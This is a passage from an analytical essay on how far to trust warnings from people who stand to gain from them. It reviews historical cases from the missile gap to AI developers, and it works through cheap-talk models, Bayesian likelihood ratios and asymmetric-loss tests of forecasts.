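Each entry in the table begins with the motive the record best supports. "Either" means both motives would predict what happened, and "neither" means sincere conviction or an honest assessment explains it better. Iraq has two rows because officials and analysts had different incentives. The influenza row covers only 1976, which has a much fuller private record than 2009.

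| Case | Errors | Certainty | Private and public statements | Contrary evidence | Remedy | Cost to the warner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile gap (Air Force) | Interest: highest on future forces | Unclear: exact figures, poor evidence | Unclear: no sign that officers disbelieved their figures | Either: cut its forecast slowly | Interest: its own missiles and bombers | None known |
| Team B | Unclear: intentions are hard to check | Neither: conviction | Neither: members believed it | Either: read restraint as patience | Unclear: regular rival reviews | Little |
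| Influenza, 1976 (CDC) | Unclear: one forecast | Fear: no figure given | Either: private odds not passed on | Either: programme continued | Either: its own speciality | Some: staff expected trouble |
| Terrorism alerts | Either: five alerts, no attack | Fear: no probability given | Unclear: old material called "new" | Fear: never below yellow | Fear: others paid for guards | Some: complaints from states and cities |
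| Iraq (officials) | Interest: all favoured war | Interest: caveats dropped | Interest: dissents left out | Either: war went ahead | Interest: a war they already wanted | None known |
| Iraq (analysts) | Either: too high on weapons | Neither: high confidence | Unclear: no analyst admitted changing a judgment | Either: no revision | None requested | None known |
| AI developers | Unclear: main forecasts unresolved | Fear: catch-all wording in the prospectus | Neither: reportedly more alarmed in private | Unclear: too early | Unclear: rules spare small firms but may hurt open models | Some: lost sales and government work |
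| Race with China | Neither: American lead stated fairly accurately | Interest: extreme claims about defeat | Unclear: little known | Unclear: gap still moving | Interest: suits each company | None known |

The test results agree most clearly for the officials who argued for the Iraq war, though even they may have believed that Iraq had weapons. The other entries are mixed, and adding them up would be a mistake because a single motive or honest error could produce several of them.

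### Advice from a sender with a stake

A reader who has identified an interested warner still has to decide how much of the warning to believe. Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) gave the standard mathematical treatment. In the model, a sender with private information sends a message to a receiver, who then makes a decision that affects them both. The message affects the sender only through that decision, and the receiver knows how far the sender's interests differ from her own.

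Crawford and Sobel's best-known example can be applied to warnings. Let the seriousness of a danger be a number t between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The receiver wants a response equal to t, while the sender wants a somewhat stronger response, t + b. Both dislike a response more the further it is from the one they want. If the receiver believed exact reports, a sender who saw 0.30 would report 0.30 + b. The receiver would learn to subtract b, the sender would learn to add more, and exact reports would become useless.

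Vague reports can still be honest. Suppose b is 0.05. The most informative arrangement has three messages, "low" for dangers below 2/15 (about 0.13), "medium" for dangers up to 7/15 (about 0.47) and "high" for everything above. The receiver responds to each message with the middle of its range, so the responses are about 0.07, 0.30 and 0.73. A sender who sees a danger of 0.40 would like a response of 0.45. The medium response is 0.15 too low for him, but the high one would be 0.28 too high, so he truthfully reports "medium" to avoid an excessive reaction.

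The three ranges get wider as the danger grows, and the highest covers more than half of all cases. An interested warner can therefore tell small dangers apart better than large ones. As b grows, there are fewer ranges, and once it reaches 0.25 no message carries any information. A scale with more levels would not help, because the warner would choose a level that was too high. Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the original proof that such arrangements exist, but confirmed the theorem and supplied a corrected proof.

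The model assumes that lying has no downside for the liar, which is rarely true. Liars risk fines, put effort into falsifying evidence, and often dislike lying. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, added such downsides and found that the sender still almost always exaggerates. The receiver expects this and discounts the claim, so on average she is not fooled. The sender cannot just stop exaggerating, because she would discount a truthful report too and conclude that the danger was smaller than it is. The sender exaggerates less when lying has greater downsides.

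Kartik's result implies that an honest warner is at a disadvantage in a field full of exaggeration. It is also a reason to put more trust in statements that could expose a company to penalties, such as the account of past events in Anthropic's prospectus. Both models assume that the receiver knows about the sender's bias, but readers of the leaked Team B conclusions did not know about it.

### How far a warning should move the reader

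In most cases, the warner either speaks or stays silent rather than giving a number between 0 and 1. A reader can then use two rates, how often the warner speaks when a danger is real and how often the warner speaks when it is not. Suppose that 100 of 2,000 possible dangers (5%) are real.

Suppose 100 of 2,000 suspected dangers are real. A disinterested warner who speaks up about 80% of the real dangers and 10% of the false ones gives 80 correct warnings and 190 false alarms, so about 30% of their warnings are correct. A defensive warner who speaks up about 95% of the real dangers and 60% of the false ones gives 95 correct warnings and 1,140 false alarms, so about 8% of their warnings are correct.

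| Warner | Speaks if danger is real | Speaks if it is not | Likelihood ratio of a warning | Probability after a warning | Probability after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinterested | 80% | 10% | 8 | 30% | 1.2% |
| Defensive | 95% | 60% | 1.6 | 8% | 0.7% |
| Always warns | 100% | 100% | 1 | 5% | Never silent |

The defensive warner's silence is more informative than the alarm. This person stays silent about only 5 of the 100 real dangers and about 760 of the 1,900 false ones, so only about 0.7% of the dangers that draw no warning are real. It therefore helps to ask such warners what they are *not* worried about. After September 11 the CIA had strong reason to fear missing another threat from al-Qaeda, so its judgment that al-Qaeda and Iraq had no alliance was strong evidence against one. Silence is strong evidence only if the warner was looking for the danger, and it is weaker if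 critics have recently punished a false alarm.

Advice that goes against an adviser's known leaning works the same way. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied a 1985 model by Calvert to foreign policy and argued that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can alert a leader to a bad policy in a way that a neutral adviser cannot. Suppose a hawk backs 95% of the wars that would go well and 70% of those that would go badly, while a neutral adviser backs 80% and 30%. If a war has an even chance of going well, the neutral adviser's opposition lowers that chance to about 22%, and the hawk's lowers it to about 14%. But the hawk's support raises it only to about 58%, while the neutral adviser's raises it to about 73%.

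Biased advisers aren't always the better choice for a leader. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Park and Squintani, 2024) finds a trade-off between an adviser who has similar aims to the leader but poor information and one who is more biased but knows more. Readers of warnings about AI face a similar trade-off, because the people who have seen the newest models mostly work for the companies that sell them.

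Agreement among warners is weaker evidence than it seems. If two defensive warners form their views separately and both speak, the probability that the threat is real rises from 5% to about 12%. If both rely on the same source, the second warning adds nothing. In the late 1950s, several agencies relied on data and assumptions from the Air Force.

### What a long run of forecasts can show

The rates in these examples are invented, but an analyst can estimate something similar from the record of someone who makes many forecasts. Economists have long tested whether forecasters are rational by checking whether their errors average out to zero. Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2005), in *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, showed that this test assumes an overestimate is as bad for the forecaster as an underestimate of the same size. If one is worse than the other, a forecaster who makes good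 use of all the available information will still tend to err in one direction.

They suppose that an error costs its square multiplied by a weight. The weight is α for an underestimate and 1 − α for an overestimate, where α lies between 0 and 1, and a value of 1/2 means that the forecaster minds both equally. Take a forecaster with an α of 0.4, who minds overestimates one and a half times as much (0.6/0.4), and who thinks economic growth is equally likely to be 2% or 4%. With equal costs the best forecast would be 3%. With these costs it is the value f at which the pull in each direction balances:

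0.6(f − 2) = 0.4(4 − f),

which gives f = 2.8.

The method reverses this calculation to estimate α from the forecaster's errors. Over ten such quarters, with growth of 2% in five and 4% in the other five, the forecaster overestimates by 0.8 points five times and underestimates by 1.2 points five times, for totals of 4 and 6 points. The estimate of α is the overestimates' share of the total error, 4/10.

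Elliott and colleagues applied the method to a survey of American forecasters that began in 1968, using the 108 people who had taken part for at least 20 quarters. Of these, 90 forecast too little growth on average. The usual test, which treats overestimates and underestimates as equally bad, found bias in 29 of the 108, where chance alone would produce about 5. When the economists allowed one kind of error to be worse than the other, the number of forecasters who looked irrational fell, in most versions of the test, to about what chance would produce. Most estimates of α lay between 0.3 and 0.5, so a modest dislike of overestimates was enough to explain the bias.

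To check that they were not mistaking bad forecasting for a response to unequal costs, Elliott and colleagues estimated α, their measure of how unequal a forecaster's costs are, in several ways from the same record. Each estimate gave extra weight to different quarters, such as those that followed a large error. If a forecaster uses information well, α should be the same in every estimate. But they acknowledge that with only a few dozen forecasts per person, this check often misses people who use information badly. The effects of unequal costs and bad use of information can also cancel out, so that a forecaster with both problems passes the usual test.

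Testing forecasts of rare disasters takes far more data. Suppose an analyst gives a 10% chance to each of 100 dangers, and 4 turn out to be real. The overestimates total 960 percentage points (96 × 10) and the underestimates 360 (4 × 90), so the analyst seems to mind an underestimate about 2.7 times as much as an overestimate. But if each danger really had a 4% chance, the number of disasters could easily have been anywhere from 1 to 8. Luck alone could therefore move the ratio for the same forecasts from 11 (with 1 disaster) to 1.3 (with 8).

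None of the seven cases has nearly enough forecasts for this method. The agencies' successive estimates of how many missiles the Soviets would have in mid-1963 all concerned one outcome, and all were too high. Taken literally, the method would imply that the estimators saw no harm in any overestimate. The officials who chose the terrorism alert level gave no probabilities, so the formula cannot be applied to their decisions.

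Even a precise estimate of α would not reveal the motive. An analyst might mind underestimates more because of an inquiry, a budget, a client who wants alarming news, or ordinary precaution, the sincere judgment that a miss would hurt the public more. Comparing people in different jobs helps more. Elliott and colleagues did so with a second, very small survey that recorded where forecasters worked. They tested whether each forecaster was rational and minded overestimates and underestimates equally, and rejected that combination for none of the 6 academics, 1 of the 12 industry forecasters and 6 of the 15 who worked in banking. A researcher with a large enough archive of intelligence forecasts could also check whether α jumped after an inquiry, which would suggest fear, or before a budget decision, which would suggest interest.

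### Where the motives mix

Many warners have both motives, as the CDC's officials did in 1976. If either motive would have been enough to produce the warning, it makes little sense to ask which one did. It may still be possible to tell whether the official would have given the same warning, in the same words, without the gain. Without it, the August 2004 terrorism announcement would not have included the White House passage praising the President, but officials had already settled on the alert itself and may well have issued it anyway.

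Interests can also shape what warners believe, as may have happened with Keegan and his hidden missile sites, and then their private and public statements will agree. Martin, in an analysis of how a governor should use biased advisers, writes that there is no way to distinguish deception and error "after the fact", because an adviser whose advice proves wrong can always claim to have done his best. The most useful evidence here is what the warner believed before having a stake, such as Amodei's worries about superintelligence in 2013.

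Some accurate warnings look false because they led people to prevent the disaster. Suppose a careful warner gives 100 warnings, 30 of the dangers are real, and the audience prevents half of those 30 disasters. The warner then seems to have been right 15 times instead of 30. The method of Elliott and colleagues would have the same problem, because it would count each prevented disaster as an overestimate. Evaluators can avoid it by looking for traces that a prevented disaster would leave, such as a plot, a virus or a half-built missile base.

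In the missile gap, satellites eventually showed that the Soviets had never built the force that the agencies expected. The 1976 vaccine programme did little to prevent a pandemic, since about four-fifths of Americans were never vaccinated and the virus did not spread among them. The warnings about China are harder to judge, because the export controls they helped to justify may have worked.

### Motive and truth

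A danger can be real even when the person warning of it has something to gain. In the example with a 5% starting probability, a warning from the person who always warns leaves the probability at 5%. Once a warning is discredited, the reader still has the other evidence, which may support a good deal of danger. The reason a warner speaks too often does not affect the calculation. If an interested party and a frightened official both speak in 95% of real cases and 60% of false ones, their warnings deserve the same weight.

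A warning is evidence of safety only if the warner is more likely to issue it when the danger is small. This can happen when an organisation warns more loudly as a threat fades because its budget is then in question. If it warns in 50% of real cases and 80% of false ones, a warning should lower the probability of a real threat from 5% to about 3%. A critic who treats an alarm as evidence of safety has to show that the warner behaves this way, and a financial interest alone does not show it.

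Sincerity is equally weak evidence of danger. Kilbourne sincerely expected a pandemic in 1976, and the members of Team B sincerely expected the Soviets to grow bolder. Doubts about a warner's motives are a good reason to trust the warner's word less, but they don't weaken evidence that others can check. In 1960, analysts checked the Air Force's list of suspected missile sites without having to decide whether the Air Force was honest.
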